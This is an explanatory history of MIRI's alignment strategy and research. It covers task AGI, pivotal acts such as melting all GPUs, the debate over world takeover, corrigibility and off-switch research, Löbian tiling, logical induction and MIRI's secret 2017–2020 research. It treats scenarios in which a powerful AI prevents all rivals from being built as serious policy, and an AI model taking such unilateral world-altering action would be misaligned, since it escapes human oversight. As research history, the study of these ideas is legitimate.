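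The argument was still going on in 2022, when the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggested that the smaller goal could even be the harder one. She argued that what an agent wants may have a fairly short mathematical description, while the last three words of "put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" hide a huge amount of complexity. Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed that she might be right, but his case for the task AGI rested more on time. He thought its builders might have only a year or two before somebody else destroyed the world, and he could not see anyone getting CEV to work that quickly. He also thought a CEV that was 95% right could lead to far worse suffering than a limited AI that was 95% right.

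### One act large enough to matter

The plan needed a task that was limited in scope but would permanently change the situation, because an AI that only painted a car pink would not protect anyone from the next team's AI. Yudkowsky called such a task a pivotal act.

Arbital's *Pivotal act* restricts the term to actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Its examples include making people much more intelligent, running copies of human minds on computers at roughly the speed of an AI, and preventing any hostile superintelligence from arising. The last was the important one in MIRI's strategy, and people now mostly use "pivotal act" to mean a single action that stops everybody else from building a dangerous AGI.

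Yudkowsky insisted on the definition because he expected people to stretch it. He imagined someone applying for a grant to study unemployment caused by AI. The applicant might argue that unemployment slows the economy, a slow economy makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Each step may be true, but having some effect on the distant future isn't the same as deciding it. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* complains that most people seem to have picked up the term from context without reading the article.

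Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, has recalled conversations at MIRI about what the act might be. One suggestion was to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. She once proposed using AI to make billions of dollars, and was told that the act had to be much bigger than that "to fix the game board".

MIRI doesn't seem to have announced the switch from a sovereign to a task AGI at the time, and people date it from memory or by inference. In a 2025 discussion, one participant remembered an intentional switch around 2016 but wasn't sure of the year. Wei Dai had an AI research tool look into it and concluded that Yudkowsky had very likely changed his mind in 2014 or 2015. The tool traced the term "task AGI" to June 2015, partly from Arbital's editing history, and guessed that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had prompted the change. But the term's first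 use shows only that Yudkowsky had the idea by then. MIRI may have adopted it later, and he describes something similar, without the name, in the October 2013 transcript.

### The plan in 2017

MIRI set out the new plan officially in a fundraising post in December 2017. It started from the outcome it wanted and asked what the likeliest way of getting there was, then asked the same about that step, and so on back to something that people could do at once. MIRI (2017) arrived at eight steps, which run here from the distant future to the present:

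1. Humanity works out what the best possible long-run future is, for all sentient beings, and brings it about. Nobody can yet say much about this with confidence, so anyone who rushes to settle it will probably make catastrophic mistakes.
2. To avoid rushing, people need a stable period. They can use it to improve their own judgement and to solve alignment for fully autonomous AGI.
3. Before that, somebody has to end the "acute risk period", in which AGI could cause an existential catastrophe within decades and everyone is deciding under time pressure.
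4. Ending it takes some technology that reduces the risk. MIRI thought several future technologies could do the job, but didn't name them.
5. The likeliest way to get that technology soon enough is to have task-based AGI do a fairly small set of science and engineering jobs. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before anything else that could end the danger.
6. Somebody therefore has to build a "minimal aligned AGI", with no more ability than those jobs require, because every extra ability makes alignment harder.
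7. The builders need two things. They must be a "strategically adequate" project with a large enough lead over their rivals to spend a substantial amount of time on safety. They must also understand their system very well, down to which problems each part of it is solving and why the parts are safe together.
8. To have that understanding at the end, leading researchers must deliberately steer towards kinds of AGI that are relatively easy to understand and align. MIRI thought that most kinds would take years of extra work to align after the fact, if anyone could do it at all.

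MIRI worked on the eighth step. It studied gaps in the field's understanding of reasoning and decision-making to learn which approaches to AGI were promising for alignment. It meant to share what it learned with leading developers, and said it was generally on good terms with them.

Some readers misunderstood the word "minimal", so MIRI added a note explaining that it described the AI's abilities, not the amount of alignment. MIRI wanted developers to over-engineer the system for safety as hard as they could, and also to build it to do as little as possible.

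Under the older plan, the makers of the first AI had to settle its goals permanently. In the 2017 plan, they only had to get one job right, and humanity could decide the rest later. Yudkowsky also no longer needed to rely on a small team. MIRI said anyone from a small Silicon Valley startup to a large multinational collaboration might develop AGI. But the plan still depended on one project being well ahead of the others and choosing to use its lead to work on safety.

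MIRI thought such a project needed strong security against spies and thieves, the ability to keep its research private, trustworthy leaders, a commitment to the common good, enough resources, and a very high priority on alignment work. Its staff also needed a "security mindset", the habit of assuming a system is unsafe until they can explain exactly why it is safe. Yudkowsky drafted a longer account of these criteria in 2017, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. MIRI repeatedly failed to produce a revision it was happy with, and released the draft almost unedited in 2022.

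In the fundraising post, MIRI said it did not believe that any existing project met all the conditions, though it saw various ways that projects could get there. Reasoning backwards from success shows what it would require but not how likely it is, and MIRI gave no probability for the whole chain. It called these steps its "mainline" route to a good outcome and thought other routes were even less likely.

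### Did MIRI mean to do it itself?

On a literal reading of the post, somebody other than MIRI would build the AGI. Bensinger drew the same distinction that month in response to a chart of AI safety strategies that he thought misrepresented MIRI's. He wrote that MIRI's own strategy was separate from its list of things it wanted some group in the world to do, and that "MIRI isn't an AGI shop".

People who knew MIRI well still disagree about whether it meant to build the AI itself. Dai's 2025 essay, which argues that the old plan was bad, originally described it as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and as he understood it, they were always trying to make technical progress on alignment, build a public field around the problem and help important decision-makers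 think more sanely. Dai changed the wording to a "world-altering" Friendly AI and dated the plan to around 2013.

Taylor argued that task AGI and pivotal acts showed MIRI was at least encouraging other people to consider taking over the world with an aligned AI. Habryka saw a "huge enormous gulf" between trying to take over the world and telling people who will build an extremely powerful AI anyway what they had better do with it. He didn't think anything on Arbital's list of pivotal acts amounted to a takeover.

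Part of this disagreement is about words. A group that can stop everyone else on Earth from building AGI has enormous power, whether or not it governs anyone. Taylor pointed out that MIRI expected the first AGI project to be so far ahead of its rivals that it could run a deliberately weakened system and still win. Arbital's warning about moral hazard also makes little sense unless the users of a task AGI would be very powerful.

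Habryka took Taylor to mean that MIRI planned to build the AI itself, but she answered that she hadn't said so. She thought it was hard to know how much influence MIRI believed it had, because so much of its work was confidential. Dai believed that a modified plan to build a task AGI had lasted well beyond 2013. He guessed that people at MIRI had different intentions, and that Yudkowsky was both the keenest to be personally involved and the most influential.

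Yudkowsky's 2011 video shows that he meant MIRI to build a Friendly AI, and Muehlhauser's footnote confirms that he was usually still talking that way in 2013. Habryka's memories are weak evidence against this, since they begin around 2015 and he allowed that things might have been different before he knew MIRI. For 2017, the published plan and Bensinger's remark both support Habryka, although MIRI's 2013 bylaws had left it free to build an AI if it judged that necessary.

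The documents don't show what MIRI's leaders hoped to do if the private research they began in 2017 succeeded. Habryka said he understood those years much less well than the others, but he thought the research was "possibly" an attempt "to maybe just build an aligned AI system".

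## What did the mathematical research produce before 2017?

In April 2013, MIRI announced that it would do less public outreach and make mathematics its main work. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had increased its outreach on AI risk, and a new centre at Cambridge was beginning to do the same. In *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, MIRI (2013) admitted that it could not match either university's prestige and doubted that more outreach of its own would achieve much.

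MIRI divided the open problems of Friendly AI into philosophy problems and mathematics problems. The philosophy problems were so confusing that nobody could yet state them clearly. One of them was how to extrapolate a person's values, which CEV depends on. MIRI hoped to turn them all into mathematics eventually, as Claude Shannon had done with the idea of information.

MIRI chose, for the time being, to work on problems that were already mathematical, largely for practical reasons. Few people could do good philosophical or strategic work on AI risk, and strategic work rested on assumptions that many academics rejected. But a mathematician can enjoy a well-stated problem without believing that AI is dangerous. When MIRI posted a draft of one result on its blog, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, commented within hours.

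These were good reasons to expect that some mathematics would get done, but weaker reasons to expect that it would be the mathematics a Friendly AI needs.

MIRI started with small workshops, at about $5,000 each, to find out cheaply what worked before it hired anyone. The first, in November 2012, had four participants, who found a way around Alfred Tarski's theorem that a formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. They showed that a system can describe its own probabilities almost exactly. MIRI later returned to this approach of replacing certainty with probability.

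### The agenda

In December 2014, MIRI researchers Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein described the programme in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. The paper covers six problem areas, and MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists a supporting paper for each.

| Area | The question |
|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How can an agent learn about a world that it is itself part of, and how can its goals refer to things in that world? |
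| Decision theory | Given what the agent believes and wants, which available action is best? |
| Logical uncertainty | How should it estimate an answer that logic already settles but that it hasn't had time to work out? |
| Vingean reflection | How can it trust a successor that is cleverer than itself, when it can't predict what the successor will do? |
| Error tolerance | How can its makers correct it or switch it off after they have made a mistake? |
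| Value specification | How can it learn what people value? |

Vingean reflection is named after Vernor Vinge, who thought nobody could predict in detail what a mind smarter than their own would do. MIRI also calls the main problem under error tolerance "corrigibility". It grouped the first four areas as "highly reliable agent design", and they took up most of the agenda.

In 2016, MIRI changed the paper's title to *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* to distinguish it from a second agenda, which was about machine learning.

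### Why an AI that relies on proof can't trust its successor

Yudkowsky's 2004 plan was for an AI to prove that each rewrite of itself would preserve its goals, so that small risks would not add up over thousands of rewrites. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem with this plan in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it can approve successors that work the way it does, as identical tiles continue a pattern across a floor.

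Suppose an operating system must never overwrite a certain file but is free to rewrite its own code. It reasons in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. It takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe, meaning that the file will survive.

The operating system now has to decide whether to install a new version of itself that finds proofs faster but follows the same rule. The old version can't check each of the new one's future actions, because it can't predict what situations will come up or what actions the new version will find. It has to rely on a general argument that the new version will act only if T proves the action safe, so whatever it does will be safe.

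For that argument to go through, T has to prove the following about every possible action:

*If T proves that the action is safe, then the action is safe.*

Anyone who trusts a formal system T believes that if T proves an action is safe, then the action is safe. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove such a statement only if it already proves that the action is safe.

Löb's proof is short. Write A for "the action is safe" and □A for "T proves A", and suppose that T proves □A → A. There is a standard way to build sentences that refer to themselves, and it gives a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then A":

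L ↔ (□L → A)

Now T can reason like this:

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves □L → A, because that is what L amounts to.
2. If T proves L, T also proves □L, because checking a proof is a mechanical job that T can describe.
3. Putting these together, T proves A. So □L → □A.
4. By assumption, □A → A. So □L → A.
5. But that is just L. T has therefore proved L without supposing anything.
6. Since T has proved L, it also proves □L, and step 4 then gives A.

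This holds whether or not A is true. If T proved the trust statement for every action, it would also prove that overwriting the file is safe, and the operating system would approve any action. For the same reason, the operating system can't use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself.

One workaround is for each version to use a weaker system than the version before it. Call the basic system T0. Let T1 be T0 plus the axiom that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 be T1 plus the same axiom about T1, and so on. An agent that reasons in T3 can approve a successor that reasons in T2, which can approve one that uses T1, which can approve one that uses T0, where the chain stops. An AI that is going to rewrite itself 1,000 times therefore has to start with T1000, and each new version can prove less than the one that built it.

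One of the reviewers whom Open Philanthropy later asked to assess MIRI's work suggested, roughly, just starting with an enormous number. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that this helps "in a sense". But MIRI did not plan to run agents of this kind. It wanted to know why the best existing models of abstract reasoning failed when they had to reason about themselves.

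Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar turned the idea into working software in 2015, using HOL, a logic in which a computer can check proofs. In their version, the height of the tower depends on how large an infinite set one assumes exists. An outside academic praised the work in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). As far as this reviewer knew, nobody had previously built such a tower to any desired height in a general-purpose logic, and only about 20 people in the world had the background to start on it immediately. But the paper did not apply the method to a program that updates itself. The reviewer also thought it lacked a component that such a program would need, a working proof checker inside the logic.

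In a 2018 update, Nate Soares wrote that he had stumbled across a solution to the original tiling problem and that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." Work on variants of the problem has continued. *Working through a small tiling result* tries asking less of the agent. The agent proves that whenever a new successor comes along, there will be a proof at that point that the successor is safe, rather than proving now that all future proofs are trustworthy.

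Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, dropped the requirement of proof and studied agents that maximise expected utility. They credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents that reason with probabilities, though Armstrong had not shown that such agents tile. They describe their own results as basic.

### Logical induction

People more or less trust their own reasoning without proving that it is sound. They think it is probably right and have some idea of when it tends to go wrong. MIRI wanted a mathematical theory of how a reasoner could do the same, which ordinary probability theory did not provide.

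Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who has already worked out every logical consequence of what it knows. For example, the axioms of arithmetic determine whether a particular digit very far into π is a 7, so the theory requires the probability to be exactly 0 or 1. But a real reasoner who hasn't computed the digit should assign about 10%. An AI is in the same position whenever it tries to predict what a long program will output or what a rewritten version of itself will do.

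Scott Garrabrant, who joined MIRI in 2015, had the central idea for a solution, which he and four colleagues published as *Logical Induction* in September 2016. The paper treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical claim pays a dollar if the claim turns out to be true, so a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of 10%. Every day a separate process proves a few more theorems, and the market sets new prices. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell according to any strategy they can compute reasonably quickly.

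A logical inductor is a process whose prices no such trader can exploit, where exploiting them means making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose, for example, that the price of "this digit is a 7" stayed at 30 cents for later and later digits of π. A simple trader could sell one share for each digit in turn. It would collect 30 cents every time and, since about a tenth of the digits seem to be 7s, pay out a dollar one time in ten. That is an average profit of

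0.30 − 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.20

dollars per share, for ever. The market therefore has to bring the price down to about 10 cents, although nobody has proved that 7s really do make up a tenth of the digits.

This condition implies that the probabilities converge over time and, in the limit, respect logic. If a quick program can generate a series of true, provable claims, the inductor learns to give them high probabilities, often long before anyone could finish the proofs. It also learns to trust its own reasoning in a limited way. If it learns that it will later assign a claim a high probability, it assigns the claim a high probability now. An agent that relied on proof could not trust its own reasoning in this way without accepting every claim.

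The paper shows that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. Each day the algorithm takes a growing list of all possible traders, combines them into one, and searches for prices at which the combined trader can make almost no profit however the open questions turn out. The time this takes grows so fast that nobody could run the algorithm on an interesting problem. Its guarantees also cover only what happens eventually, so they don't limit how wrong the prices may be on any particular day.

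One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers had raised this second problem about an earlier MIRI paper on the subject. A system with that kind of guarantee could be certain of something false when its computing time ran out, as long as it would have corrected the error with more time. The reviewer wanted to know whether a fixed system was behaving reasonably now.

Soares answered complaints about speed by saying that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. The existing ideal theories of learning from evidence could not run on any computer, however large, so even a method too slow to use was progress.

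### Probability instead of proof

MIRI got some good results from its work on provability before it moved on, and one of them relies on Löb's theorem itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

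The two programs cooperate, although it looks as though each will wait for the other forever. Let C stand for "both programs cooperate". If T proves C, each program can find a proof that the other will cooperate, so both do, and C is true. This argument can be carried out in T, so T proves □C → C. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves C, and both programs cooperate. If T is sound, neither can be cheated, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Andrew Critch of MIRI showed in 2016 that the result also holds for programs with limited time to search for proofs.

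Proof is less useful when an agent has to compare its own options. A program with no randomness will take only one action, so any statement that begins "if I take the other action" has a false premise. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false premise is true whatever comes next. The agent might therefore prove that the other action would lead to disaster and also that it would lead to paradise.

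MIRI wrote in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that its recent work on decision theory used "probability and topological fixed points in settings where we used to use provability". It said it made this change because most of its progress on Vingean reflection had come from these methods.

A fixed point of a function is a value that the function leaves unchanged. Consider a program that asks an oracle whether it is about to output 1, and then does the opposite. Both "yes" and "no" are wrong. But suppose the oracle answers at random, saying "yes" with probability p. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1 − p, so for the oracle's answer to match the program's behaviour we need

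p = 1 − p

and p must be 1/2. MIRI's "reflective oracles" apply this idea to every program that can consult the oracle, and a theorem about fixed points guarantees that consistent answers always exist. Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano used them to model agents that reason about one another as part of the same world.

### Where the progress was

Soares scored each year's progress from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable") and compared it with his predictions. MIRI's 2017 update includes the scores and his predictions for that year's public research.

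| Area | 2015 (predicted) | 2016 (predicted) | Prediction for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalised induction | 5 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 (3) | 4 (1) | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 1 (3) | 1 (3) | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 (1) | 2 (3) | 1 |

"Naturalised induction" is the part of the world-models problem about learning from inside the world. MIRI scored its own work, rating the largest result in each area that year, so even a 5 doesn't mean that it had nearly solved a problem.

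MIRI was learning a good deal about how an ideal agent might reason, but very little about how to correct an agent or what to make it want. It needed progress in those last two areas, at the bottom of the table, to build the task AGI it had come to favour. That AGI was supposed to be safe largely because people could give it a bounded job and stop it if it went wrong.

Research on the off switch illustrates how much remained to be done. In comments written before the Open Philanthropy review, Yudkowsky described four stages that this work would have to pass through. First, people joke that it might be dangerous to be the one holding the switch. Second, they realise that "utility indifference", which means making an AI neutral about whether anyone switches it off, is an open problem. Third, they solve it for an imaginary AI with unlimited computing power. Fourth, and much later, they find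 a version that works with whatever kind of machine learning people are really using. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein found that Armstrong's first proposal failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot of progress because it showed people what the problem was. By this reckoning, MIRI was at the second stage.

The low scores may partly reflect MIRI's choice to concentrate on reliable reasoning, where it saw the most problems that people could already work on. In July 2016, MIRI announced in *New paper* (2016) that half of its research time would go to the machine-learning agenda, and it classed most of that work as error tolerance or value specification. But Soares expected only limited progress in both areas in 2017. He also expected less new public research overall that year, partly because MIRI was moving effort into private projects.

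### What outsiders thought

Open Philanthropy examined this research in 2016 to decide how much money to give MIRI. It asked for the best results of the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent five, four about logical uncertainty and one the HOL software. Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, a researcher at Google Brain, served as technical advisers, and two of them reviewed each paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, spent about 100 hours on his own trying to understand the agenda. Everyone on Open Philanthropy's side then met for a day to discuss it.

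The advisers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from the HOL paper, and compared the total to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. One outside reviewer found gaps in the main proof of a paper on learning from delayed feedback, and Taylor later filled them. Another, who had looked at a few of MIRI's papers, wrote, "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities".

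The comparison with a graduate student is too harsh as a verdict on MIRI as a whole. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, and logical induction was still unpublished and had been presented only to Dewey and Christiano. Soares had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed. He gave a 20% chance that they would think one of the papers on logical uncertainty was good, and 8% for another. He thought neither was very interesting by itself. One gave a way to assign probabilities that respect logical relationships, the other gave a way to learn from patterns, and the obvious methods for each did not fit together. Trying to combine them had led to logical induction.

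The advisers' doubts about relevance are harder to answer. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning (training large neural networks) produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, all the leading AI systems are built with deep learning, and these systems are improving very quickly. But some advisers thought a version of MIRI's approach could be valuable. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

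Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years. It gave several reasons for the grant besides the research, including MIRI's early work explaining the alignment problem and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. It was also unsure of its own judgement. MIRI (2016) said the grant was its largest to date and that most of Open Philanthropy's criticisms were reasonable.

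A year later, Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, described in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). The grant followed a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research on balance, given its advisers' views, but it now saw a better case that the work had some real chance of being extremely valuable.

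### Deconfusion

One of Open Philanthropy's advisers thought MIRI was imagining a powerful AI that reasons by proving theorems. The adviser expected real systems to rely mostly on rules of thumb, and doubted that Löb's theorem would matter to them. Soares wrote in his comments that building real AI systems out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal", and that advanced AI would almost certainly not run on logic. He also agreed that people probably wouldn't be able to prove strong claims about the AIs they built, a view very different from the 2004 plan.

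He defended the research on other grounds, arguing that a rule of thumb approximates an ideal method and probably won't work very well if the ideal doesn't work. MIRI therefore imagined designing a safe AI with a computer the size of Jupiter, and looked for what its researchers still wouldn't know how to do. It used logic because mathematicians already had good logical tools for making statements about programs.

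One reviewer preferred research like a recent fix for Q-learning, a popular way to train AIs by trial and error that tends to make them overestimate how good their situation is. Soares thought such research was worthwhile but that other people would do it anyway. He traced most of his disagreement with the advisers to two beliefs. He thought a superhuman AI would be much harder to make safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that it was easier than the advisers thought for basic research to change what kind of advanced AI people would build first.

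MIRI later called what it was trying to do "deconfusion", which Soares defined in the 2018 update as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". To illustrate this, he recalled wondering as a ten-year-old how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By the age of 20 he could think about infinity clearly, because he could learn the concepts that Georg Cantor and others had worked out. MIRI hoped to work out the right concepts for ideas like "optimisation" and "aiming" an AI at a goal, and to pass the results on to whoever was going to build AGI.

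Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, wrote that without this concept MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane". She pointed out that logical induction involved "no practical engineering at all", yet MIRI had been thrilled by it and had anxiously checked that it was safe to publish.

Soares thought logical induction gave at least a clue to why people say "probably" about mathematics. That is a real gain in understanding, but outsiders can't easily tell how much closer it brings anyone to a safe AI. Soares acknowledged this difficulty in 2018 when he described the engineering-heavy projects MIRI had since begun. He wrote that the case that these projects were reducing confusion so far rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible.

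## What was the private research push of 2017–2020, and why did it fail?

In 2017, MIRI began moving much of its effort into new research that it kept private. Its senior staff had come to think AGI might arrive sooner than they had expected. One reason was AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. In a few months, AlphaGo had gone from unable to beat even the weakest human professionals in standard play to dominating the best ones.

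AlphaGo worried MIRI because MIRI saw no great new idea in it. Existing, fairly general methods, given plenty of computing power, had run into surprisingly few obstacles on a game that people find very hard. So fewer breakthroughs might be needed for those methods to reach human ability in other fields. MIRI also noticed that AI was attracting more money and talent, and that top groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI now stated AGI as their goal.

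On average, MIRI's researchers thought AGI before 2035 was somewhat more likely than they had a year or two earlier. They disagreed about timelines, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability to no AGI by 2035. MIRI concluded that its relationships with existing AI companies mattered more, since there would be less time for new companies to appear, and that it should favour research that could produce useful results sooner. It also now thought AGI was more likely to resemble the machine learning of the day.

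That last belief seems to conflict with MIRI's next step, which was to look for a replacement for machine learning's basic method. This is partly because the work predated the new timelines. Benya Fallenstein had begun a predecessor of it in about 2015, and Nate Soares had been considering some related alternatives that year. MIRI also believed that an AGI built on the same principles as existing systems would be too opaque to align in practice. If so, the sooner such an AGI could arrive, the more urgent it is to find another way to build one.

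### What MIRI was trying to build

Nate Soares described the new research in general terms in November 2018. It grew out of separate ideas from Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, and its most ambitious part was a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" to use instead of gradient descent.

Gradient descent works for almost any task, but it doesn't let people choose the goals of the network they are training. Soares compared this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for spreading their genes but produced people who want things that used to go along with doing so. People now use their intelligence to get ice cream, video games and birth control.

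MIRI wanted a method that would be as widely applicable as gradient descent but would produce systems that people could understand and aim. The method didn't have to be as fast or as easy to use. Soares wrote that MIRI's algorithms would not be able to recognise pictures of cats any time soon. He hoped the work would help answer, among other questions, whether there is a "loophole-free" way to limit how much optimisation happens inside an optimiser. With such a limit, a designer could check that a task AGI was not searching any harder than its job required.

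MIRI was also looking for parts of thinking that could be "very transparent as cognition". Early AI researchers often wrote out symbols and rules by hand, which made their programs easy to read, but such programs tended to be very bad at tasks like recognising a face. Neural networks recognise faces well, but in 2018 their makers could explain little of how they did it. MIRI hoped to get some of the early programs' readability without going back to hand-written rules.

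Finally, MIRI was experimenting with a few alignment problems that it considered deeper than any previously tried on a computer. Soares did not say which ones.

The researchers built software to test their intuitions, along with tools that let them do this quickly. They wrote much of it in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematically minded programmers. Every part of a Haskell program has a type, which describes what the part takes in and what it gives back, and the computer rejects a program whose parts don't fit together. MIRI also wanted its recruits to know about some more elaborate type systems, in which a type can express a mathematical claim and writing a program of that type proves the claim.

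Working in software also let MIRI make use of more people. Until then, it had only known how to speed up its research by hiring a rather unusual kind of mathematician. Now it wanted strong software engineers, who didn't need a PhD or machine learning experience.

Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to end soon, and that some of them hoped it would eventually give them a way to approach every basic problem of aligning a task AGI. He thought MIRI would be at the centre of a rare period of scientific excitement for at least the next several years.

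This is nearly everything that is public about the new directions. MIRI has still not published their technical content.

Even if the research had fully succeeded, someone would have had to use it. MIRI was explicitly not trying to match machine learning on efficiency, speed of development or ease of deployment, so a company in a close race would have had little reason to switch. The natural user was the careful project in MIRI's 2017 plan, but no such project existed yet, and shorter timelines left less time for one to form.

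### Why keep it private?

At first the secrecy was provisional. In 2017, MIRI said that its exploratory work would stay private at least until late that year, and that it would think again in the autumn. By November 2018 it had gone much further and made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would now stay inside MIRI unless somebody made a decision to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Soares gave five reasons:

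1. MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the danger from AI.
2. Half-formed ideas would not be much use to other people. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists can skip the notes and wait for the equations.
3. Researchers would get further if they didn't have to write for outsiders or defend their intuitions to them.
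4. The research might help people build more powerful AI, and researchers could think more freely when they did not have to worry about this.
5. Even if a worry of this kind turned out to be silly, it was better to tell colleagues the idea first and decide later whether it was safe to publish.

Soares used two analogies to explain when safety research would make AI more dangerous and when it wouldn't.

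The harmless case is interval arithmetic, which tracks the rounding errors computers make. If a number lies between 3.9 and 4.1, an ordinary program might treat it as 4 and give its square root as 2. Interval arithmetic keeps both ends of the range and returns another range, 1.97 to 2.03, so the user knows how wrong the answer could be. This takes more computation than ordinary arithmetic, so discovering it wouldn't make anyone's computer faster. If MIRI's results were like that, it should share them with everyone.

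Probability theory is the worrying case. Along with statistics, it was central to how people discovered machine learning, even though it can't recognise a cat by itself and a programmer can build a network that recognises cats without thinking much about probability. A good theory of how to aim an optimiser might similarly lead, several steps later, to better optimisers that nobody knows how to aim. Soares thought it was very hard to predict what an insight would lead to, so MIRI preferred to wait before releasing one, possibly for a very long time.

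Publishing was most dangerous if AGI was a long way off. If deep learning was already very close to AGI, a new theory would hardly have time to change how people built it, and MIRI could publish without much risk. MIRI's staff disagreed about how far off AGI was, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if it was near.

So MIRI hurried because AGI might be close, while keeping its research private in case there was more time. The two precautions were compatible, but if AGI was close, secrecy deprived MIRI of outside help when it had the least time to manage without it.

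Soares also thought secrecy would speed up the work. He and other researchers had noticed themselves flinching away from ideas before working out whether they were dangerous. MIRI tried retreats and dedicated rooms where everyone knew that nothing would leave without a long and irritating bureaucratic process. People reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely there. These reports are decent evidence that worrying about publication had been inhibiting them, but weaker evidence that the extra ideas were any good.

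MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. It would be harder to attract new researchers and to find out who was good to work with. Other people's research would no longer benefit from MIRI's insights as they came, and MIRI would get less useful criticism in return. Donors would struggle to tell whether the work deserved their money. Keeping secrets also takes administrative work and causes social friction. Soares said MIRI would work hard to offset some of the recruiting problem and that he was not very worried about holding other researchers back, but that MIRI would probably suffer the other drawbacks in full.

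This had become feasible for MIRI by 2018. It had more money, and so many other people were now trying to interest researchers in AI safety that it no longer felt much need to do so itself.

### Growing on trust

At the end of 2017, MIRI set out to hire about ten research staff within two years. Donors had been generous that year, partly because cryptocurrency prices were at a peak, and 42% of what they gave was in cryptocurrency. MIRI reported raising about $5.1 million more in 2018, including $1.4 million from Open Philanthropy and $1.02 million from an anonymous Ethereum investor.

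MIRI spent much of the extra money on recruitment. In 2018 it ran eight workshops for computer scientists with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches techniques for clear thinking. One participant joined MIRI full-time and four became interns. MIRI also hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer, who was free to pursue his own interest in programming languages that are both fast and highly reliable. By December 2019, MIRI had made eight research hires, and a ninth, due in February, would bring the research team to 20 (MIRI 2019). It planned to add about ten more by the end of 2021.

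Open Philanthropy became by far the largest donor, giving $4.38 million, or about two-thirds of the roughly $6.4 million in support that MIRI (2020) listed for that year. This was almost nine times its 2016 grant, which it had made after reading the research and doubting its value. By 2020, most of the work was not public. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also funds work on threats to humanity, gave $903,000.

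Smaller donors had very little information for judging MIRI. One reviewer, who compared AI safety charities every year mainly by their papers and budgets, found MIRI's new policy awkward to deal with. If some research is dangerous to publish, it would be wrong to press MIRI to publish it to get donations. But an organisation might also publish nothing because it has nothing to publish, because its staff enjoy believing they have exciting secrets, or because it has something to hide.

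The reviewer considered two ways round this. Donors could trust people of impeccable character whose moral code they understood, but the reviewer didn't think the staff of MIRI, or of many other organisations, met that standard. Or a few large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else. The reviewer hadn't heard of any such arrangement at MIRI.

A year later, the reviewer added that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent enough that they must at least believe their work was important. But many talented, reclusive teams have spent years on work that turned out to be pointless.

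MIRI's public research gave few clues. Scott Garrabrant, who led the work on agent foundations, had predicted how much progress MIRI would publish in 2018, using the same 1-to-5 scale as Soares had earlier.

| Area | Predicted for 2018 | Garrabrant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

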